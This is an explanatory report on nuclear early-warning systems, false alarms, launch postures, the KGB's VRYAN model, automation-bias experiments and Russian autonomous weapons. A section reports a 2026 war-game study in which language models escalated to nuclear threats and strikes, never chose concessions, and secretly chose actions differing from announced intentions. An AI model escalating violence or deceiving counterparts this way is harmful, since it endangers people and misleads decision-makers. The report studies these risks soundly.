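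Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when relations with the West were tense, computers at a satellite control centre south of Moscow reported an American missile launch and then four more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite picture available to them showed no missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, reasoning that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over Montana reflected sunlight to the satellite because the sun, the missile field and the satellite were in line. Soviet engineers had positioned the satellite to view the missile fields from the side in order to avoid reflections. The next year the Soviet Union began using another satellite, with a different viewing angle, as a backup.

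Podvig considers the danger of that night somewhat exaggerated. The alarm had apparently reached the General Staff automatically, alarms arrived there with some regularity, and leaders would have responded with at most the preliminary command. This is an inference from procedure, because there is no record of what the General Staff's officers thought.

The Norwegian rocket of January 1995 resembled an American missile by coincidence. Forden and colleagues found that its last stage rose above the Russian radar's horizon at about the height and speed of a submarine-launched Trident missile, with a burnt-out stage trailing at about the right distance. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American ICBMs would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion on that path could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Russian satellites watching the American missile fields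 detected no launches, which probably helped end the alarm after about ten minutes. The story that Yeltsin held an emergency conference is doubtful. Podvig found no disinterested source to confirm that anyone activated the leaders' terminals that day, but he did find some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day.

A less famous case resembles the American alarm of 1979. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran training data for a visiting party official without telling any superiors. Every command centre up to the General Staff received a warning of a Chinese attack, which officers cancelled about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In both cases the sensors had worked properly, but false data had entered the computers between the sensors and the people.

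### How much an alarm proves

How far an officer should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Let π be the chance that an attack begins in a given hour, d the chance that a sensor detects an attack, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm in an hour without one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

P(attack | alarm) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

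The top is the chance of a real attack that sets off the alarm. The bottom adds the chance of a false alarm.

These numbers are illustrative, because the true ones are secret or unknown. Suppose d is 0.95 and f is 1 in 10,000 per hour, or a little less than one false alarm a year. In calm times, let π, the chance of attack, be 1 in 10 million per hour, or roughly 1 in 1,100 per year. The chance of a real alarm is then 0.000000095 per hour and that of a false one 0.0001, so an alarm has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, with π at 1 in 1,000 per hour, the chance of a real alarm rises to 0.00095 per hour while that of a false one stays at 0.0001, so the same alarm has about a 90 per cent chance of being real.

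| What the sensors show | Chance of a real attack, calm | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, alarm | 0.1% | 90% |
| Two independent sensors, both alarm | 90% | 99.999% |
| Two sensors, both alarm, but 1 in 100 false alarms has a cause that affects both | 8% | 99.9% |
| Two independent sensors, one alarm and one silent | 0.005% | 32% |

If the sensors are independent, both give a false alarm in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, which is why a second sensor raises the calm-time figure from 0.1 to 90 per cent. But if 1 in 100 of each sensor's false alarms comes from something that sets off both, such as a computer that handles both streams of data, double false alarms become about a hundred times more frequent and the figure drops to 8 per cent. Nobody could test for this in advance, because 100 million hours is more than 11,000 years. Engineers therefore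 have to assume that the sensors are independent or argue for it from the design.

The last row shows why crises are so dangerous. In calm times, a radar that detects nothing almost rules out an attack, but in the crisis it still leaves about a one-in-three chance that missiles are on the way.

American procedure applied this reasoning crudely. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) by Barrett and colleagues quotes Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the general judgement of how likely an attack was. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a bad enough crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a single false alarm from satellites or radars could produce high confidence. The rule is defensible if the crisis has raised π to 1 in 1,000. If it has raised π only to 1 in 100,000, an alarm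 from one sensor has a 9 per cent chance of being real. No intelligence service can measure π precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because of a mistaken warning. They combined the historical rate of alarms with assumptions about crises and leaders, and ran the model 10,000 times. The median estimate was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean 2 per cent, with a range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 per cent. Crises take up less than 0.2 per cent of the time in the model but account for about half of the risk.

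The model's weak point is its estimate of the chance that leaders would fire. For crises there was no case to draw on, so the model treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For calm times it uses a single case, the 1995 Norwegian rocket, which gives an average of one in three. If Podvig is right that the rocket never led to a decision by Yeltsin, the same method would have no case and would give an average of one in two, so evidence that the 1995 incident was less dangerous would raise the estimate. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to particular outputs.

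### Launch postures in the United States, Russia and China

American usage distinguishes two versions of firing before impact. Barrett and colleagues define "launch on warning" in the narrow sense as needing a signal from only one family of sensors, and "launch under attack" as needing signals from both satellites and radars. Waiting for both leaves less time to decide. By their best guesses, adopted from earlier work, an American president would have about 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an ICBM attack when relying on one family and 15 when relying on both, while Russian leaders would have 16 and 11. These estimates allow more time than Blair's schedule. For missiles from nearby submarines, the best guess is zero minutes, except that an American president relying on one family would have about three.

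Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require warning from both types of sensor in normal times and accept one in a crisis, though they note that planners may deliberately keep this uncertain. Some officials opposed launching on warning altogether. According to the National Security Archive, Odom argued against it in 1979 because the electronic warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American ICBMs were under attack. The retaliation would also have hit empty Soviet silos.

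The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. According to Podvig, it had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders time to decide, and the satellites that came later could confirm an attack but did not give them more time. In the early 1980s it began to move towards what Podvig calls "launch from under attack". This sounds like the American term but means firing after the first warheads have exploded, while others are still on their way. An American planner who thought the two terms meant the same thing would have misjudged when the Soviet Union might launch its missiles.

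Russia's published doctrine has since moved closer to launch on warning. The 2020 version allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia wants attackers to consider that it might launch on warning, but doubts that this is its preferred option. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the system could detect a massive attack but was less dependable at detecting smaller ones. Russia has since built new radars and satellites, so this judgement may be out of date.

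China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. Early-warning counterstrike, its version of launch on warning, fits the promise if an enemy has really fired, but launching on a false alarm would be a first strike. The Pentagon puts China's detection time for an ICBM at 90 seconds, which leaves little room for improvement because the missile is hidden in the lower atmosphere for roughly its first minute. A Chinese alert within four minutes almost certainly comes from satellites alone, because even American radars need about ten minutes to detect an ICBM.

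China could wait for its radars before firing, but Richter and Tom think it probably has no firm rule requiring it to. If China acts on satellites alone, it belongs in the first row of the table.

### Missed attacks

Western writing on warning systems is mostly about false positives, alarms without an attack. Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese military thinking, argued in *Fear of false negatives* (2018) that Chinese experts worry more about attacks that the sensors miss. China had far fewer warheads than the United States and kept them at lower readiness, while stealthy and very fast American weapons threatened to reach them with little warning.

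A state with that worry will lower the threshold at which its software reports a missile. Suppose this raises the detection rate from 0.95 to 0.99 and makes false alarms ten times more frequent, at 1 in 1,000 hours. The system now misses 1 attack in 100 instead of 5, but it gives eight or nine false alarms a year, and an alarm in the crisis has a 50 per cent chance of being real, down from 90 per cent. Adding a second sensor involves a similar trade-off. If each sensor detects 95 per cent of attacks and officers act only when both give an alarm, they miss nearly 10 per cent of attacks. If they act on either alarm, they miss 0.25 per cent but get twice as many false alarms as with one sensor.

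Leaders also have a threshold for firing. Let F be the harm of firing at a false alarm and M the harm of holding fire during a real attack, which is the difference between retaliating now and retaliating later with whatever survives. Firing does less expected harm only if the chance of a real attack exceeds F / (F + M). If F is 99 times M, a leader needs to be 99 per cent sure, and if the two are equal, 50 per cent is enough. A state whose submarines will survive loses little by waiting, so its M is small and its threshold is close to certainty. Better American weapons against Chinese missiles raise M for China, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to fire on weaker evidence, and the United States would be the victim of a mistaken launch.

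### Machine learning in warning systems

The main argument for machine learning is that it could reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known signatures, or spot the unusual readings of a failing sensor. A program that spots such readings might have helped in June 1980, when the first software fix missed the fault. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss.

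The strongest reason for caution is the shortage of data, which SIPRI lists among the limits on military AI. Satellites have recorded many test launches, space launches and missiles fired in conventional wars, and decades of sunlit clouds, but never a nuclear attack. Engineers can therefore train and test a program on the things that cause false alarms and measure how far f has fallen, but they cannot measure d for an attack that an enemy has planned to escape detection. For that they have to rely on simulations, which contain only what their makers thought of, and progress in AI does not remove this difficulty.

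Reducing f is still worthwhile. If it fell tenfold in the example, to 1 in 100,000, an alarm in the crisis would be real 99 per cent of the time. In calm times an alarm would be real only about 1 per cent of the time, so officers would still have to disbelieve nearly every one. That may become harder as the system's record improves. Petrov doubted the computer partly because the system was new and had a record of errors, and Podvig counts this poor reputation among the things that reduced the danger. An officer who has watched a system work perfectly for ten years has less reason to doubt a false alarm, and automation bias also makes doubt less likely.

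An enemy could also try to cause the failure by feeding a warning system doctored inputs, which could hide a real launch or create a false warning. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no known remedy. Shanahan adds that an error in one model may spread to others that use its output.

A program that merges satellite and radar data creates a more ordinary problem, because a flaw in it is a shared cause of the kind in the table's third row. The officers of 1979 and 1980 avoided this problem because they could see the sensors' own signals separately from the faulty display. A warning system that uses machine learning can keep this protection if a separate program handles each kind of sensor and the raw readings stay on the screen. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* also recommends an air gap, a physical separation, between warning systems and launch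 commands, so that a false warning cannot lead to a launch order without human action.

### Testing a missile or striking near a radar

On 14 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired two missiles from the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, where launches were not unusual. American computers calculated a fan of possible impact points for one of them that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. The alert ended five minutes later, when tracking put both impacts in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) records that the duty officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to call it. To foresee the alert, the Soviet crews would have needed to know how early the American software calculated possible impact points and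 how wide an area they covered.

Anyone planning a rocket test needs to know which radars will detect it, what the first few minutes of flight will look like on them, and whether the rocket will cross a path that real missiles would take. The number of rockets also matters, because a system that treats one missile as a probable accident may report a salvo directly to the leadership. Advance notice helps only if it reaches the radar operators. Norway announced its 1995 launch beforehand, but the notice probably never reached those in Russia.

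Barrett and colleagues estimated that the median yearly risk in their model would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if the United States and Russia both kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believed that the other was doing so.

Striking a warning site is more dangerous than testing near one, because the loss of a sensor can count as evidence of an attack. According to Blair, NORAD worried that saboteurs might be behind an unexplained failure, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated such a failure as a positive sign of attack. The appendix by Barrett and colleagues quotes a similar reading of Russian doctrine, under which an attack on key parts of the early-warning system could justify a nuclear first strike. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, in May 2024. But Ukraine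 has no nuclear weapons, so the strike could not have been the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. An American strike on the same radar could have been the start of an American one. Under a rule like NORAD's, the loss of the radar would count as one positive sign of attack and the crisis itself as the other.

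## Software that judges an opponent's intentions and advises leaders

Somebody has to judge how likely an attack is before any sensor reports one. This probability is π in the formula for alarms. Intelligence officers and politicians usually make the judgement, but in the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, began to use a computer for part of it.

### VRYAN

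The KGB named its computer model VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which was secret until the United States declassified it in 2015. According to the review, the KGB had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model.

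The Soviet program's database held more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. They covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. State planners supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

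The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and gave the Soviet Union a score on the same scale.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant to the KGB |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result for 1984 |
| 40 | Critical. Below this, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

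According to a partly censored passage of the review, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. But the Advisory Board found no evidence that the Politburo had ever made contingency plans based on the score, and the model apparently was not connected to military operational plans.

VRYAN measured strength, while the KGB's analysts judged intentions. They assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they took a falling Soviet score as a sign of growing danger. American promises could not raise the score. Suppose the weighted total for the United States grew by 4 per cent a year and the Soviet total by 2 per cent. The Soviet score would then fall from 45 to 40 in about six years, even if the United States built no more missiles. Nobody could check the weights, because the only great war available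 for comparison had been fought almost entirely without nuclear weapons.

Soviet leaders may still have trusted the model's results. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the Advisory Board suspected that a model that seemed scientific would have appealed to them. An article that American officials collected after the war scare described a Soviet method that "cataloged and computerized" the balance of forces and gave supposedly "highly objective" results. The National Security Archive suggests that the article may refer to a computer that, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, was in the Soviet Defence Ministry.

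### What the spies looked for

In May 1981 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. The KGB made finding evidence of such preparations its top priority, and the name VRYAN came to refer to this worldwide search as well as to a computer model. A special institute had until November to work out what officers abroad should report. Some officers thought the rush had produced badly conceived questions.

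The resulting list, which the Advisory Board reproduced, included the airfields that served President Reagan's airborne command post and the activities of the National Security Council. KGB officers were also to watch the flow of money and gold on Wall Street and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because rich people would hide their valuables if they knew a war was coming. The KGB also wanted information from State Department officials at or above the level of deputy assistant secretary, because it believed they might talk.

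The bias came from what the KGB asked its officers to find. Its instructions to stations described a growing threat of war and told officers to discover the enemy's "concrete plans" for a surprise attack. The list of things to look for included signs of war but nothing that would count against it. An officer who found no plan could not prove that there was none, but any odd movement of gold was worth reporting. Many senior KGB specialists on the United States had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views, but there was no obvious way to enter those reservations in a database of weighted indicators.

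Events inside the Soviet Union also affected the search. When Brezhnev died in November 1982, intelligence officers in at least two Soviet missions abroad went on alert until the funeral and watched for signs that the United States would exploit the confusion.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was a yearly NATO exercise in which officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In November 1983, NATO forces went through a full simulated release, and crews loaded aircraft with dummy weapons realistic enough to fool Soviet spies, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The original script also had parts for the defence secretary and the president. The KGB's list covered political decisions leading to war, so anyone working from it would have found plenty to report.

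During Able Archer, the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and the Advisory Board wrote that some of its other military and intelligence measures had previously appeared only in real crises. In a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, the Board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of the alert and did not respond. The Board thought they were right but had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them Soviet thinking might have changed.

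In two estimates, from May and August 1984, American intelligence had concluded instead that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their statements to the contrary were propaganda. Some historians also doubt that the danger was great. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives in former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that observers there had watched the exercise calmly and that the intelligence project behind VRYAN was far from ready in 1983. This does not necessarily contradict the Board's account, since the computer could have been running long before spies were sending it much information.

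The evidence on both sides is limited. The Advisory Board interviewed more than 75 American and British officials and called its own account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence, while the files of the Soviet Union's allies are an indirect guide to what a few men in Moscow believed. Some Soviet leaders in those years probably feared an American first strike, but the case that they nearly acted on this fear in November 1983 is much weaker. VRYAN's role is less certain still. The Board could not tell how far the model influenced the Politburo's thinking, and one exercise could hardly have changed a score that depended on budgets and natural resources. If the model mattered, it probably did so earlier, by convincing its users that the danger was growing.

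American analysts in 1984 had no equivalent of VRYAN, but in the Board's view they still misread their opponent. They settled on the most probable explanation and wrote as if it were certain. The Board wanted them to give the probability of each serious explanation and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Even a modest chance that the Soviet fear was real gave the United States reason to change how it ran its exercises.

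### What the United States, China and Russia use now

The best-documented systems of this kind work near nuclear command rather than inside it. They are decision-support systems, which gather information, assess a situation or recommend actions to a person. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which recognises objects in images and combines the results with other data to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before 2026, twenty people using Maven in an American army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US command for the Middle East reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

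Outsiders have mainly official statements of intent about nuclear command itself. General Anthony Cotton, who then headed US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions. His statement rules out a machine that orders a launch, but it allows software that summarises intelligence, estimates what an opponent will do next or drafts options for the president. There is no public information on which of these tools American officers use.

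Rival planners can reasonably infer that systems like Maven already affect what American nuclear commanders see, because intelligence about a conventional war would also reach the people who advise the president on nuclear war. No government has confirmed this inference.

China and Russia have published less. Kahn and colleagues name both among the powers experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, but they are describing conventional war. The Chinese research on merging sensor data that Richter and Tom reviewed is closer to nuclear command. It is not publicly known whether Russia has a successor to VRYAN.

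### Do people follow the machine?

How much such systems matter depends on what people do with their advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment on this question with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds, with ten or seven seconds for each picture. In most test rounds they then received a suggestion, from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training.

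On average, people changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With an AI adviser, the rate was about 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those in the middle, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it more than people who know nothing or a lot. People who had done badly in the practice rounds were also more likely to switch.

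These percentages do not measure automation bias directly, because switching is the right thing to do when the advice is correct. To separate good advice from bad, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test in 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also gone to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed a wrong suggestion in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include the trials in which the AI was right, which were about half the total. When the AI was wrong, the civilians followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent, according to the study's statistical model.

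The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets had also been much better at the practice task, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

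Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and treat this as algorithm aversion, the habit of preferring one's own judgement to a better machine's. This figure probably overstates the problem. The number of trials in the analysis is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

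Still, people can die when operators distrust a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under stress, did not believe it.

The most important limit of these experiments for nuclear advice is that participants could check the answer themselves. Kahn and colleagues measured bias only in the easier rounds, where anyone could compare the wings and tail in the picture with a guide. A president who is told that an opponent is probably bluffing has nothing to check that advice against. The experiments also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose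 accuracy varied. A good record could therefore make bad advice harder to spot, just as it could make false alarms harder to spot.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Unlike VRYAN, large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read reports, argue about an opponent's motives and recommend a move. In February 2026 a study from King's College London received wide attention because AI models had reportedly used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of its war games.

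Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, 21 in all. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, then announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number, up to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

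| What Payne counted | Actions that qualify | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling by both sides | Any step from a public statement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" upwards | 95% |
| "Tactical nuclear use" | Strikes on military targets, but also every higher step, including two that only threaten a strategic attack | 95% |
| Strategic threats | A threat to destroy cities, a final warning or an all-out attack | 76% |
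| Strategic nuclear war | An attack on the capital and population centres | Three occurrences |

The quoted 95 per cent is the figure in the second row, or 20 of the 21 games. A game could count if a model threatened cities without firing anything, so the number in which a weapon exploded may be somewhat lower. Some nuclear use was also unintended. Nuclear actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being pushed one to three steps higher by a simulated accident, and at least one accident happened in 86 per cent of games. An accident could turn a threat against the opponent's forces into a tactical strike. Accidents led to two of the three all-out wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen lesser actions. Gemini chose the third deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction".

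The rules also rewarded escalation. Whichever side chose the more extreme action gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Nuclear exchanges wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Payne had no human players in the same game, so it is unclear whether people would have escalated as fast. An earlier study that Payne cites did compare language models with national security experts, in a simulated US–Chinese crisis, and found the models more aggressive.

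The results still deserve attention. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the opponent back down. After a tactical strike or a more escalatory action, opponents backed down in 4 of 28 cases by one of the study's counts and in 18 per cent by another.

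The same model could also behave very differently. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical use 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it crossed the threshold every time and won three-quarters of them. Payne suggests that training had taught it restraint, which gave way when the alternative was certain defeat. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of them about national survival, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The percentages for each model also depend on only a handful of games.

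For decision support, the models' forecasts may matter more than their moves, because a real adviser would answer questions about the opponent rather than command a state. Payne found that Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's next move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These errors are large because, although the scale runs to 1,000, all the steps from a formal protest to all-out conventional war lie between 3 and 100. GPT-5.2 was at least 200 points too low in 11 per cent of its forecasts. In one game Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into an all-out attack.

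Payne's games show that a model can reason fluently about a crisis and still recommend opposite things depending on how the crisis is described. An official would find this hard to detect from a single answer. But twenty-one games with invented states cannot show what advice a model would give a real president, who would have other advisers and could ask it to explain itself. Newer models have also replaced all three that Payne tested.

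### Keeping the final say

Military officials often answer worries about AI and nuclear weapons by saying that nobody is automating the decision to use them, and on the public evidence they are right. Shanahan saw no sign in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to do so, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to give such decisions to language models. Decision support could even make leaders safer. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, used properly, could process information faster and leave leaders more time to think in a crisis.

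A leader can keep the final say and still have very little to decide. If software chooses which of ten thousand reports reach the president and which three options go on the page, it has excluded the rest before the president begins. Horowitz and colleagues warn that automated systems could narrow leaders' options in this way, and that people under pressure may surrender their judgement to the system. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation's procedures can also cause excessive trust in software. If standing procedures require officers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, training them to be sceptical will not help much, because they are following orders.

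Human staff also filter reports and limit options, as the American estimates of 1984 showed. So whether software makes matters worse depends on whether leaders can question it as they would an adviser, and whether they get a second opinion from people who have not used it. If every agency relies on the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right, just as two alarms from one faulty computer are weak evidence of an attack.

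VRYAN is the best historical case, but it does not settle the argument because nobody has shown that one of its scores changed a decision. It had no authority to launch anything, but its monthly scores went to the people who had that authority.

### What a rival would need to know

The rival of a state that uses such software most needs to know what the software counts as threatening. In 1983 an American planner who had seen the KGB's list would have known that moving the president's airborne command post or rehearsing the release of nuclear weapons would prompt reports to Moscow. NATO could then have announced more about the exercise in advance or kept senior politicians out of it. The planner would also have known that some of what alarmed the KGB, such as American economic growth, was nothing the United States could or would change.

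A rival would find it harder to learn which facts a language model treats as threatening, because there may be no list. The model's makers do not write down these facts or how much weight each has. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour suggests that the rival would need to know the instructions and the scenario as well as the model's name, and to learn them again after every update. Even the state using the model may be able to find out which facts it treats as threatening only by testing it on many imagined crises.

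The rival also needs to know how much the leaders trust the software. A warning score could have helped to start a war if the Politburo thought it scientific, but would have been harmless if the Politburo ignored it. The rival can't learn this from a manual, because trust depends on the leaders' education, the system's record and who else is in the room. It can also change when one leader replaces another, and the Soviet Union had four leaders between 1982 and 1985.

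Here too, disclosure would carry a risk for the system's owner. An attacker who knew that the KGB watched for movements of gold and paintings could have left them in place until after its strike. An attacker who knew which signals a modern system relied on could likewise suppress them or plant reassuring ones. So the rival will usually have to guess which of its ordinary activities look like preparations for war.

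## Autonomous weapons that carry nuclear warheads or hunt them

VRYAN could affect a war only through the people who read its scores, whereas a weapon that steers itself does damage directly. Ballistic missiles have steered themselves for decades, but they fly for about half an hour on a path that a computer can predict from the first few minutes. Russia is developing two nuclear weapons that would travel alone for many hours or days and could change course on the way. Several states are also working on non-nuclear machines that could help find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces.

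### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Poseidon is an uncrewed underwater vehicle, shaped like a giant torpedo, that a submarine would launch towards a distant coast. Burevestnik is a cruise missile, which flies through the atmosphere like an aircraft. A small nuclear reactor powers each, so neither would run out of fuel on an intercontinental journey. Vladimir Putin presented both in 2018 as answers to American missile defences.

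In October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, reported that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Norwegian military intelligence watched the test from a distance, but according to RMF24's *Wzmożona aktywność wojskowa w Rosji. Odpalą „latający Czarnobyl”?*, Russia published no film of the launch and no data that would let outsiders check the figures. The Polish broadcaster also reports that all 13 tests between 2017 and 2019 failed, and that in 2019 an explosion during the recovery of missile parts from the White Sea killed five specialists. Later in October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon, which had run on its reactor for some time.

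Russia continued work on both Poseidon and Burevestnik in 2026. In July, Putin said Poseidon was in its final stage and heading for combat duty, according to *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство* (Aleksei Petrov, 2026), on the Russian state news site Vesti. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reported that the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry up to six Poseidons, was on trials in the White Sea by August. It must still complete its trials and win the navy's acceptance before it enters service, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*. Russia also moved both of its Il-976 missile-tracking aircraft to Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site, in August. The Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen thought this might mean another Burevestnik test, according to The Insider's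 *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

Russia has said much more about how far and fast the two weapons go than about how anyone would control them.

| | Poseidon | Burevestnik |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | About 10,000 km, by Russian figures | 14,000 km in the 2025 test, by Russia's account |
| Speed | 130 to 185 km/h, by different accounts | About 930 km/h on average in the test |
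| Time to cover that distance | 54 to 77 hours | 15 hours |
| Navigation | Not public | Not public |
| Contact with controllers | Not public; most radio cannot reach it at depth | Not public |
| Recall | Unknown | Unknown |
| Behaviour when cut off | Reportedly "autonomous", without details | Unknown |

Some of how Poseidon navigates can be inferred from physics. It supposedly travels as deep as 1,000 metres, where seawater blocks the signals of navigation satellites, so it has to work out its position from its own movements, perhaps checking the result against a map of the seabed. If it misjudged its movement by 0.1 per cent, it would be 10 kilometres off course after 10,000. That might not matter much if it were carrying a very large warhead to a coastal city, but it would matter if it had to find the mouth of a harbour.

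Seawater also makes recall difficult. Radio at extremely low frequencies penetrates a few hundred metres, and Russia has a transmitter for it on the Kola Peninsula, but sending a few characters takes minutes. A stop code could be that short, so Poseidon could in principle respond to one if it rose far enough and had its receiver on. Russia has not said whether Poseidon would do this. Recall matters more for Poseidon than for a ballistic missile because governments could agree on a ceasefire during the two or three days it needs to cross an ocean.

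If Poseidon lost contact with its operators, it might turn back, sink itself, wait or carry on. SIPRI notes that it will reportedly operate autonomously, but that word can also describe a machine that simply follows a programmed course. Loss of contact is normal at 1,000 metres, so a Poseidon programmed to treat it as a sign that Moscow had been destroyed would attack by mistake, and one programmed to abort would be useless. The simplest design is for people to make the decision before launch and for the vehicle to carry on even without contact. This is only an inference, and Russian engineers may have chosen a different design.

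Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that a Poseidon could in theory stay near the United States for years. It would then need either a way to receive an attack order or rules for attacking without one. Honrada, in *Новая российская подводная лодка с ядерными торпедами будет искать бреши*, cites a suggestion in the American naval magazine *Proceedings* that Poseidon might become a semi-autonomous part of Perimeter. No public evidence supports this.

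Radio signals can reach Burevestnik in flight, so controllers could in principle redirect or recall it. Il-976 aircraft receive data from missiles during tests, but this does not show that the missiles can receive commands. A recall link would also give an enemy a signal to jam or imitate, and the designers may have left it out for that reason.

### Armed, lost or attacking

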